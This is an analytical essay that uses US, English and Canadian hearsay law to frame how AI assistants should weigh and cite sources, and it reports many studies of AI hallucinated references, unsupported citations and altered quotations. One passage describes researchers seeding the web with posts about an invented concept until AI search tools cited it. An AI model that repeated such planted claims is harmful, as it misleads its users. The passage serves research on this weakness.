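Traditionally, the person who heard a present sense impression was also at the scene. In *Houston Oxygen Co. v. Davis*, a 1942 Texas case, a woman said that the people in a speeding car must be drunk and that she would find them wrecked further along the road. Someone with her had seen the same car and could testify to its speed. According to *§ 33.04 Present Sense Impressions*, the court admitted the remark because there had been "no time for a calculated statement".

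The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argued in 2012 that smartphones and Twitter weaken this safeguard. In Afzali's summary of the argument, the recipient of a message may be nowhere near the event, and nothing guarantees that the author wrote it when the event happened. Bellin argued for a new exception for electronic messages in *eHearsay* (2013), but the federal rules still have none.

Suppose Susan had texted "Tom's just walked past the bakery" to a friend in another city. The timestamp shows when she sent the message but not when she saw Tom, and she could have rewritten it several times first. Her friend can't confirm that Tom was there. But the text preserves her exact words, so the court does not have to rely on the friend's memory.

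A public post has the same strengths and weaknesses, but its author may have more reason to lie, because dramatic posts attract followers and sometimes advertising money. The author can also prepare a false eyewitness account before anything happens.

### Timing, observation and emotion in online posts

The two exceptions combine three properties that an AI system should assess separately: how soon the author wrote, whether the author saw the event, and how upset the author was. Posts about a warehouse fire, for example, could have any combination of these.

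| Post | Close in time | First-hand | Strong emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm across the road and the roof has just come down." | Yes | Apparently | Not obvious |
| "Praying for everyone in that horrible fire!!!", from another country | Yes | No | Yes |
| A firefighter's calm account a week later | No | Yes | No |
| A news site's live update based on unnamed posts | Yes | No | No |

First-hand observation matters most, because writing quickly does not help someone who saw nothing. The firefighter's account is probably the best of the four on how the fire spread, although it would not qualify under either exception. An AI system can look for signs that the author was there, such as original photographs or details that match the location, but it should treat "I'm across the road" as a claim to check.

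Closeness in time mainly guards against faulty memory and later pressure. Emotion in a post deserves no credit, because anyone can type exclamation marks and the reader can't see whether the writer is upset, as the officer who met Portis could.

Early first-hand posts are also better evidence for some facts than for others. A person at the scene can usually tell that something has exploded, but not who was responsible or how many people have died. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, people near the finish line correctly reported explosions within minutes. In the following days, internet users who had seen nothing named innocent people as suspects.

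### How AI assistants have handled breaking news

AI assistants have often failed to make these distinctions. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed about 130,000 posts on X to see how the platform's assistant, Grok, handled fact-checking requests. Many users asked about a video of a wrecked airport. The video looked like immediate first-hand evidence but was AI-generated. Grok sometimes denied that the airport had been destroyed and sometimes said that strikes had damaged it, occasionally within the same minute.

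NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. NewsGuard connects the change to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to unreliable pages. NewsGuard designs some of its prompts to elicit falsehoods and sells data to AI companies, so the increase is more informative than the 35% itself, which is not a typical error rate.

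*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a broader study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered news questions in general. Journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so current error rates may be quite different.

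An AI system can sometimes reasonably decline to answer in the first hour of an emergency, but it can usually do better by being selective about what it takes from early posts. It could cite several apparent eyewitnesses to report that a warehouse is burning, give the time of their posts, and say that the cause and the number of casualties are not yet known. It should check again whenever someone repeats the question, because a casualty count from the first hour is unlikely to be adequate the next day.

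Newer reports should not replace older ones on every point, however. Suppose a worker who escaped the fire posted that the emergency exit was locked, then withdrew the post after meeting with the warehouse's owner. The original post might be more reliable than the retraction because, as with Portis's call, the worker wrote it before anyone with an interest in the story could change it.

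## Repeated claims, original documents and accurate quotation

The hearsay exceptions discussed so far each concern one statement by one person, but claims on the web have often passed through several people. For example, a local newspaper may quote a worker's post about a locked fire exit, a national site may rewrite the newspaper's story, and an AI system may then summarise the national site's version for a reader. Three evidence rules deal with the errors that this repetition can introduce.

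| Rule | What it requires | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | A separate justification for each statement in a chain | Trusting a rumour because a careful person wrote it down |
| 1002 | The original document, from a party who wants to prove what it says | Relying on a faulty account of the document |
| 106 | The omitted part of a statement, if fairness calls for it | Misleading people with an accurate but partial quotation |

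### Hearsay within hearsay

Suppose a car hits Susan, and a nurse writes in the hospital record, "Patient says a car struck her leg." The record contains two out-of-court statements, the nurse's and Susan's. Under Rule 805, as Justia reproduces it, hearsay within hearsay is admissible only if "each part of the combined statements conforms with an exception to the rule". Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* also uses a nurse's note as its example. The note can qualify as a business record. Susan's words can qualify under Rule 803(4), which covers what patients say to get medical treatment. The exception exists because patients have good reason to tell the truth to the people treating them.

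If the nurse had added "Patient says Tom ran a red light", a court would normally exclude that sentence, even if the nurse had recorded it as carefully as the rest. The medical exception does not cover it because the traffic light has no bearing on Susan's treatment. Similarly, no exception covered what people at the scene told the policeman in *Johnson v. Lutz*.

A court can exclude a chain of repeated statements because of one weak link. An evidence text on vLex quotes *Burns v. Board of County Commissioners* (2003), in which Jim Batiste had told Burns about a comment that Batiste "may or may not have heard" himself. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited Rule 805 against admitting the comment.

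The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay*, on a state rule identical to the federal one, argues that a chain is as trustworthy as a single hearsay statement if every link satisfies an exception. This is too generous, because small risks accumulate. Say that three people retell a claim in turn, and that each preserves it with probability 0.9, regardless of what the others do:

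0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

This is the probability that the claim survives, not the probability that it is true. To see the effect on the evidence, take Susan's remark that Tom was in town, which had a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Suppose that whenever the chain garbles her remark, the last person says Tom was in town 30% of the time, wherever he was:

(0.729 × 0.6 + 0.271 × 0.3) ÷ (0.729 × 0.1 + 0.271 × 0.3) ≈ 3.4

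The ratio falls by almost half, even though everyone in the chain was 90% reliable. Real chains can do better if someone checks the story. A journalist who calls Susan, for example, removes the earlier retellings from the calculation, which is a good reason to prefer a source that did its own reporting.

### Three articles and one press release

Several sources that agree can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and then finds three articles that each support it with a likelihood ratio of 4. If three reporters investigated separately, the ratios multiply:

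independent: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of about 94%

If all three articles copy one press release, the reader has only one piece of evidence:

copied: 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%

The other two articles add no further evidence, because those newspapers would have copied the company's release whether or not it was true (their likelihood ratio, given the release, is 1).

Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose one of the newspapers made a few calls before copying the release, and would have run the story with probability 0.5 if it was true and 0.4 if it was false. Its article then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the reader's probability that the story is true from 50% to about 56%.

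An AI system that counts how many pages agree would wrongly treat copies as independent. To find pages that share a source, it can look for shared wording, the same quotation from the same spokesman, or links to the same document. A shared mistake is an especially good clue, since two reporters working separately are unlikely to misspell a name in the same way.

People can also manufacture agreement. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. Most of the other topics they tried did not take hold, perhaps because an invented concept has no genuine pages to compete with.

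### The original-document rule

Rule 1002 requires a party who wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph to produce the original. The common-law version of the rule dates from a time when clerks copied documents by hand and often made mistakes. Under Rule 1003, a photocopy is now as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the content when the original has been lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the original in bad faith.

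The artist Lee Seiler failed on this last point in *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1986). Seiler accused the makers of *The Empire Strikes Back* of copying the film's giant walking machines from his drawings, but he could produce only reconstructions made after the film's release. The trial judge found that he had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling against him. Without the originals, nobody could tell whether he had based the reconstructions on his earlier drawings or on the film.

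The rule applies only when the content of a document is in question. A hotel clerk who remembers Tom checking in on Friday can testify to it, even though the hotel has a record. But if the clerk knows about the check-in only from the record, the party calling the clerk must produce the record.

The same distinction is useful for AI citation. A system that writes "the ministry's report blames the contractor" is making a claim about a document, so it should open the report instead of relying on a newspaper's summary. If it writes only that the bridge collapsed on Monday, the newspaper may be as good a source as the report. An exact copy of an article on another website is a bit like a photocopy. It can prove what the article originally said, but it may lack the first publisher's later corrections.

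### Completeness and the 2023 amendment

An accurate quotation can still mislead. The committee's note on Rule 106 gives the example of a murder suspect who says that he owned the gun but sold it months before the killing. A prosecutor who quotes only the first half makes it sound as if he still owned the gun when the killing happened. Rule 106 lets the defence have the other half introduced without waiting for its own turn to present evidence.

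Before December 2023, courts disagreed about whether a hearsay objection could exclude the rest of a partly quoted statement. Some held that a party who misleads the fact-finder with part of a statement forfeits the right to object to the rest, according to committee papers published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025). The federal amendment, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), adopted that position by letting the opponent complete the statement "over a hearsay objection". It also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements. Pennsylvania's rule had no provision on hearsay objections, according to a comparison of the two rules by Pennsylvania Courts (2025).

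The opponent can insist only on whatever the fact-finder ought in fairness to consider at the same time, not on the entire document. This limit also suits AI answers, which have little room for long quotations. If a study says that a drug "reduced symptoms in mice but not in the human trial", an answer that quotes "reduced symptoms" needs the rest of that phrase, though it can leave out how the researchers housed the mice. An AI answer has no opposing party to supply missing words, so the system has to complete its own quotations.

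### Sources that do not exist

AI systems make versions of all these errors, and they can also invent sources, most often when a model writes references from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Software then looked for each title in four indexes. The share of answers naming a paper that the software could not find ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%.

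Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented. Models also misdescribed real papers, typically by naming the right first author and making up the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its answers. The test may be harder than ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages originally contained an invented reference, and a suitable paper may not exist for some.

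Web search makes the problem much smaller. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) followed the links in answers from ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed. Between 3% and 13% of all the links both failed and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those addresses had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete.

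Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Cited but Not Verified* and found that at least 94% of links worked for each of the 11 commercial models.

Invented references also get into published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references could not be matched even before language models became common, because of typing errors for example, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In preprints that journals later published, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. A reader who trusts the journal may therefore trust a reference that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up.

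### Real sources that do not support the sentence

A working link to a relevant page is no guarantee that the page supports the sentence. Several studies from 2025 provide a baseline:

- SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers by Kevin Wu and colleagues, found that between 50% and 90% of models' responses were not fully supported by their own sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.
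- Salesforce researchers had criticised the citations of AI search engines in a 2024 audit. In a 2025 sequel, DeepTRACE, they found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.
- In the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study, Gemini accounted for much of the serious sourcing trouble, with a rate of 72%, while the other three assistants stayed below 25%.

Results for newer models are not clearly better. Onweller and colleagues asked models to research a question and write a report, then had another model compare each claim with the page it cited. Among the commercial models, the share of claims that passed ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). The test is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and fails any claim the grader is unsure about. The difference between these results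 and those of earlier studies is therefore weak evidence about whether models have improved.

The same model's claims passed less often when it was allowed to search more. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Longer searches may also produce more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong.

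Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where errors enter AI research systems. These systems often divide the work among several agents, an arrangement the researchers compare to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, one agent searches, another writes notes on what it found, and an "orchestrator" turns the notes into a report. The researchers compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. They found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences in the notes, but only 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences.

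Even so, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, presumably because many faulty notes never made it into those reports. About 31% of the errors in the reports were claims that the agent's material did not support. Most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations, so the reader could not confirm the claim from the cited page, though it may have been right.

### Altered and cut quotations

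Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be the exact words of the source. In a BBC study from February 2025, 13% of the quotations that AI assistants attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

Recent models can copy much more reliably when they are given the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation, which software looked for in the guideline. Eleven models copied at least 94% of their quotations correctly, allowing for small differences in formatting. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors. Three smaller models did worse, including GPT-4.1 mini, which copied 66% correctly.

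An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out necessary context. Hirsch and colleagues tested whether extracts that software had copied word for word from a page kept their meaning when read alone. In one system, AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts had lost necessary context, and in another, MS-Agent, 6.4% had. These rates are low, but a report with 100 extracts would contain about four to six such cases, and a search for the exact words would not detect them because the words do appear on the page.

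### Copies in place of the first source

Few studies measure how often AI systems cite a copy when the original is available. The best-known is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools an extract from each of 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each extract listed the original among the first three results.

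The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Some cited republished versions even when the original publisher had a deal with the AI company, as Perplexity Pro did for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles. Ten articles are too few to give a reliable rate, and all eight tools have changed since. The task was also unusual, because people rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from.

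Research systems can make a version of the same mistake. Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited notes written by one of its own agents instead of the web page the notes described. This is like a witness citing their own diary as the source for what Susan said.

### AI-written sources

Some of the pages that AI systems cite are themselves AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) is an audit of the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector called Pangram classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment. The search-marketing firm Graphite found a similar share, 18%, among articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*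 (2025).

For comparison with these figures, the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 sample, and on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. AI search tools may therefore cite AI-written pages less often than they would if they picked recent pages at random, although the studies used different methods and dates. Google's AI Overviews are a possible exception. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit in which they cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones on questions where a bad answer could harm someone's health or finances, even after allowing for search ranking.

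All these estimates depend on software that guesses authorship from style, and many pages mix human and AI writing. An AI-written page can be accurate, but it usually retells other accounts without adding any observation, since the model that wrote it did not visit the museum or see the fire. If the page summarises a newspaper story that the AI system has already found, it should not count as further support. An AI system would do better to use such a page to find its sources, and cite those.

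### Copying from stored text and checking each sentence

Developers can prevent many of these failures by giving part of the work to ordinary software, which copies text without rewording it. A system that combined the main methods would work like this:

1. It saves the text of each page it opens, with the address and date.
2. The model picks out relevant passages by their position in the saved text, and software copies the words.
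3. The model writes each sentence from those passages.
4. A second model compares the sentence with the passages and looks for anything they do not support.
5. The first model finds more evidence for the unsupported part, rewrites it or removes it.

Saving the page in step 1 shows that the source exists, but a system that skips that step can still test its links afterwards. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that opens each link and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept suggesting addresses the tool had already rejected.

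The copying in step 2 has to bypass the model. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model with access to a database of papers can still corrupt the records while it processes the search results. The safer design sends the record straight from the database to the list of references. Anthropic offers a similar feature for quotations that links each citation to exact character positions in the source document.

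The results from Zhang and colleagues show that exact quotations still need the comparison in step 4. For each model, the table gives the percentage of claims that had at least one accurate quotation, the percentage that the quotations fully supported, and the percentage that had full support after another model searched the guideline for missing evidence.

| Model | Accurate quotation | Full support | Full support after search |
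|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

In one example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention 12 weeks. Most of the shortfalls were added details like this one. Less often, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was or applied it to too many patients. The large gains from a second search suggest that the better models had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. An instruction to quote support for every point helped most models somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfalls.

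The model that makes this comparison also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that their grader agreed closely with two human annotators. The more complicated method in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which also has to name the type of error, matched human labels 76% of the time. As an invented example, suppose 30 of the 100 sentences in a draft lack support, and a checker catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the supported ones. The checker removes 24 unsupported sentences and 7 supported ones. Of the 69 sentences left, 6 still lack support, or about 9%. That is much lower than 30%, but readers still can't assume that every remaining sentence is supported.

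Simpler changes can also help. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes in AI-Q with the original extracts, so the orchestrator worked from the source's own words. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each figure had a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The share of citations that supported their sentences also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

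A sentence can pass all of these checks and still be false. The PayPal article named Alex Chriss as chief executive, so a checker that compared the answer with the article would have approved it. The three newspaper articles that copied a press release would also pass, because each supports the claim. To discover that they share an original source, the system would have to follow their links, search for distinctive phrases and compare dates. It could then cite the press release and attribute the claim to the company.

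## Fixed categories or case-by-case weighing of sources

A judge who applies the hearsay exceptions first asks what kind of statement a party is offering. The judge will normally admit an excited utterance because of its kind, even if they would not have trusted it in everyday life. The alternative is to judge each statement on all its circumstances. US rule-makers have rejected this approach more than once, while English civil courts and Canadian courts have largely adopted it. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice between restricting a system to approved kinds of page and letting the model weigh whatever it finds.

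### The Selma clock tower and the residual exception

On July 7, 1957, the clock tower of the Dallas County Courthouse in Selma, Alabama, fell into the courtroom. The county found charred timber in the wreckage, blamed lightning and claimed on its insurance. The insurer blamed structural weakness and offered a newspaper article about a fire in the tower in 1901 to explain the charring.

Sonenshein and Fabens-Lassen, in *Has the Residual Exception Swallowed the Hearsay Rule?*, trace the modern law to a 1961 case about a newspaper report of a fire nearly sixty years earlier. The county objected that "[y]ou cannot cross-examine a newspaper", and the federal appeals court accepted that no recognised exception covered the article. It upheld the article's admission anyway because nobody had better evidence of the fire, and a small-town reporter was unlikely to invent one in a building that every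 reader could see.

In the same year Jack Weinstein, an evidence professor and later a federal judge, proposed that courts rule this way routinely. He objected that an exception for a class of statements admits every statement in the class, including those the court does not need or cannot rely on. Under his proposal, the judge would weigh each statement's value as evidence against the risk of prejudice, the time it would take and the availability of better evidence. The party offering the statement would have to notify the other side in advance, and the judge could comment openly on its weight.

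The Advisory Committee, which Weinstein joined, came close to adopting a similar scheme. Jonakait (1986), in *The Subversion of the Hearsay Rule*, describes a 1969 draft with only two exceptions, one for declarants who could testify and one for those who could not. Both depended on whether the circumstances offered assurances of accuracy. The draft kept the old categories only as illustrations and listed 23 of them under the first exception.

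By 1971 the committee had turned the categories back into rules. It argued that Weinstein's approach would give judges too much discretion, make rulings less predictable, make trials harder to prepare for, complicate pretrial procedure and require substantially different rules for civil and criminal cases. These reasons concern the difficulty and fairness of running trials, not whether categories pick out more accurate statements, so they are little help in deciding which method would give the reader of an AI answer better information.

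As a compromise, the committee added a residual exception for trustworthy statements that none of the categories covered. The House of Representatives deleted it, and the Senate restored it for use "very rarely, and only in exceptional circumstances". Sonenshein and Fabens-Lassen argue that many federal courts have used it much more freely. Thirty states had adopted some version by the time they wrote, and courts in many of those states were stricter.

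The exception is now Rule 807. Until 2019, a statement needed guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those behind the specific exceptions. Judges found this hard to apply because those exceptions cover statements as different as a hotel record and a scream, which have little in common to compare a new statement against. The amended rule, as quoted in a 2021 opinion reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, requires "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness", judged on the totality of the circumstances and any corroborating evidence. The statement must also be more probative than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain.

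In 2016, the Seventh Circuit applied the older wording of the exception in *United States v. Maurice D. Moore*. Prosecutors wanted to use reports to prove that certain telephone numbers belonged to a man named Hayden, but the trial judge excluded the reports for that purpose. On appeal, the prosecutors argued that the reports were business records, but the Seventh Circuit decided the appeal on Rule 807 instead. Hawkins (2016) quotes the court's warning that overuse could create "the exception that swallows the hearsay rule". The judges, who included Posner, nevertheless found the exception "particularly apt" for these reports.

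### Posner's proposal and Richter's reply

In his separate opinion in *Boyce*, where Williams wrote for the majority, Posner proposed replacing much of the hearsay article with a simplified Rule 807. Courts would admit any reliable hearsay if jurors could understand its strengths and weaknesses and it made a correct verdict significantly more likely. He was not trying to exclude more hearsay. The court's clerk sent the opinion to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2014), which put it on the agenda for its April meeting, but the fixed categories are still in force.

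The condition about the jury's understanding is unusual because it concerns the audience. A sponsored review might mislead only readers who don't know how sponsorship works.

Richter (2015), in *Posnerian Hearsay*, answers Posner with an argument about costs and benefits:

1. Lawyers who can predict what evidence a judge will admit can estimate what a case is worth, and settle it.
2. Case-by-case rulings are harder to predict, so litigation would cost more.
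3. Different judges would treat similar statements differently, which is unfair.
4. Judges assessing reliability would fall back on the same folk psychology that Posner derides, so accuracy would improve little.
5. Appeals courts would gradually build new categories out of the individual rulings.

Richter calls the assumptions behind some of the present hearsay exceptions overly broad, if not fictional. She would rather repair individual categories or find a new approach that doesn't depend on reliability.

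The fourth step is the most important for AI citation, because a model that has learned from human writing has presumably learned human folk psychology too. The argument from predictability applies less well here. Readers of AI answers aren't deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, and predictability also helps deceptive publishers on the web. A publisher who knows that a system treats local newspapers as reliable can disguise an advertising site as one. Readers do have an interest in consistency, since two people who ask the same question should not get opposite answers because the model weighed the same page differently.

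### The complaint in *Crawford v. Washington*

In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court had already complained that courts were inconsistent in judging reliability. Michael Crawford had stabbed a man who he said had tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. The state's marital privilege kept her from testifying, so the prosecution played her recorded statement to the police, which cast doubt on his claim of self-defence. At the time, the prosecution could use such a statement if it fell within a long-established exception or had its own guarantees of trustworthiness.

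The trial judge found several of those guarantees, including that Sylvia was an eyewitness describing recent events. An appeals court applied a nine-factor test and found the statement unreliable, partly because she had admitted shutting her eyes during the stabbing. The state's highest court then found it reliable because it closely matched her husband's account.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in his opinion that reliability is "an amorphous, if not entirely subjective, concept". He cited cases in which courts had treated opposite circumstances as signs of reliability.

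| Circumstance | Reliable, according to one ruling, because | Reliable, according to another, because |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | The accusation was detailed | The accusation was fleeting |
| Custody | The speaker was in custody and facing a charge | The speaker was not in custody or a suspect |
| Timing | The speaker made the statement at once | Two years had passed |

Colorado's highest court made both rulings on timing. The Supreme Court had also said that accomplices' confessions implicating a defendant were highly unlikely to pass the reliability test, but Scalia cited a study of later appeals, which found that courts had admitted such statements in 25 of 70 cases.

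The Court therefore required cross-examination for statements like Sylvia's, however reliable a judge thinks they are. Its criticism of weighing is persuasive, but the examples don't prove that either ruling in any pair was wrong. Detail is good evidence of honesty if a liar would not have known it, but poor evidence if the police had already mentioned it. Weighing becomes a problem when a judge can cite detail as a reason to trust a statement without explaining why a false one would have lacked it. A language model asked why it relied on a page could also cite detail without giving that explanation.

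### The six factors in section 4 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995

Under section 1 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English courts can no longer exclude evidence in civil cases for being hearsay, even if it has passed through several people. Section 4 requires the judge to consider any circumstance that bears on the evidence's reliability, and lists six.

Suppose a customer sues a roofer over a leak and offers an email in which a neighbour wrote that the roofer had left tiles loose.

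- **Whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker.** If the neighbour still lives next door, the judge will wonder why the customer has brought only an email. An AI system can ask whether it could have opened the first source instead of a summary.
- **Whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events.** An email from the afternoon of the repair is better than one from two years later. On a web page, the date of the observation matters more than the date of the last update.
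- **Whether the evidence involves multiple hearsay.** The neighbour may be repeating what a window cleaner said. In a US court, each link would need its own exception, while an English judge just gives a long chain less weight.
- **Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters.** "Anyone" includes people who passed the statement on. The neighbour may be honest, but the customer chose which emails to show the court, much as a company chooses which reviews to quote.
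- **Whether the statement was edited, made in collaboration with someone else or made for a particular purpose.** The customer's lawyer may have drafted the email for the lawsuit. A page rewritten to attract AI citations raises the same concern.
- **Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation of its weight.** The customer may be relying on the email because the neighbour would do badly under questioning. Online, a site that hides its owner or removes the dates from its articles deserves similar suspicion.

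The Act does not say how much each factor counts or how to combine them, which allows the inconsistency that Scalia described. The factors also overlap. If the neighbour wrote the email to help the customer win, that is both a motive and a particular purpose, and a judge who made a full deduction for each would discount the email twice. In principle, the judge could avoid this by using a likelihood ratio, which requires estimating how probable the email would be if the tiles had been sound.

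English judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, which removes the worry that jurors will overvalue hearsay. Criminal courts kept more of the old structure. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 admits hearsay in defined situations, such as when a witness has died or is too frightened to testify. It also has a "safety valve" that lets judges admit other statements in the interests of justice after considering nine factors. England accepted the separate civil and criminal rules that the US committee had wanted to avoid.

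### Canada's test of necessity and reliability

Canada applies a general test in criminal trials too. Since the early 1990s, its courts have admitted hearsay outside the traditional exceptions if it is necessary, usually because the declarant can't testify, and reliable enough for the fact-finder to consider. Those exceptions still exist, but in rare cases a party can keep out a statement that fits one by showing it fails the general test.

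In *R. v. Khelawon* (2006), residents of a Toronto retirement home had accused its manager of assaulting them. By trial, four of the five complainants had died and the fifth was no longer fit to testify, so the hearsay was clearly necessary. The Supreme Court of Canada still refused to admit one resident's recorded interview with the police. He had been frail, his mental capacity was in question, and his injuries could have come from a fall, but nobody could now question him about any of this. The Court explained that hearsay can be reliable enough when there are good substitutes for cross-examination or when the circumstances make the statement trustworthy. It also allowed judges to consider supporting evidence, as Rule 807 now does.

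*R. v. Bradshaw* (2017) limited that use of supporting evidence. Roy Thielen told the police that he and Robert Bradshaw had committed two murders, and re-enacted them on video. He then refused to testify at Bradshaw's trial. Other evidence confirmed many details of the murders, but it didn't show that Bradshaw had taken part, and Thielen would have known those details even if he was lying about Bradshaw. The Court excluded the re-enactment. It told judges to work through four steps before relying on supporting evidence:

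1. Identify the part of the statement that matters to the case.
2. Identify the hearsay dangers that affect that part.
3. Think of other explanations for the statement, even speculative ones.
4. Ask whether the supporting evidence rules those explanations out, so that truth or accuracy is the only likely one left.

This partly answers Scalia's complaint, since a judge can't simply cite detail as a sign of reliability. The method would also catch a common mistake in checking web pages. If a post about a riot gets the street and the weather right, its author probably knows something about the riot, but those details don't support the claim that the police fired first. The last step is too strict for most AI answers, however, because a reader deciding which museum to visit can use a claim that is only probably true.

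### How AI models weigh sources

In an early experiment, reported in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein collected web pages that disagreed about contested questions and measured which ones influenced the models' answers. The results suggested that a page's relevance to the question mattered a great deal, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, mattered little. The models they tested are long out of date.

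Later experiments show that models do react to who is speaking, though not always sensibly. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. With no author named, the models mostly gave similar ratings. When the same text was attributed to a Chinese author, all four agreed with it less, and the drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek. In *Whose Facts Win?*, models favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the order. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that several of twelve models had strong preferences for particular sources, which persisted despite instructions to set them aside.

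These results look more like the product of unwritten categories than of weighing circumstances. The model rates a ministry as more credible than a blogger before taking into account how either got its information. A court's categories have the advantage of being written down, so lawyers can read them and argue that one is mistaken.

Some evidence supports filtering. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which extra reasoning improved models' fact-checking scores by only 0.06 points on average. Open web search helped more, but unevenly. OpenAI's models often found credible sources such as the fact-checking site PolitiFact, while Google's rarely cited anything relevant. Giving the models selected, high-quality evidence produced much larger gains. But somebody has to assemble that evidence first, and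 nobody will have done so for an event that happened the same day, such as a bridge collapse.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

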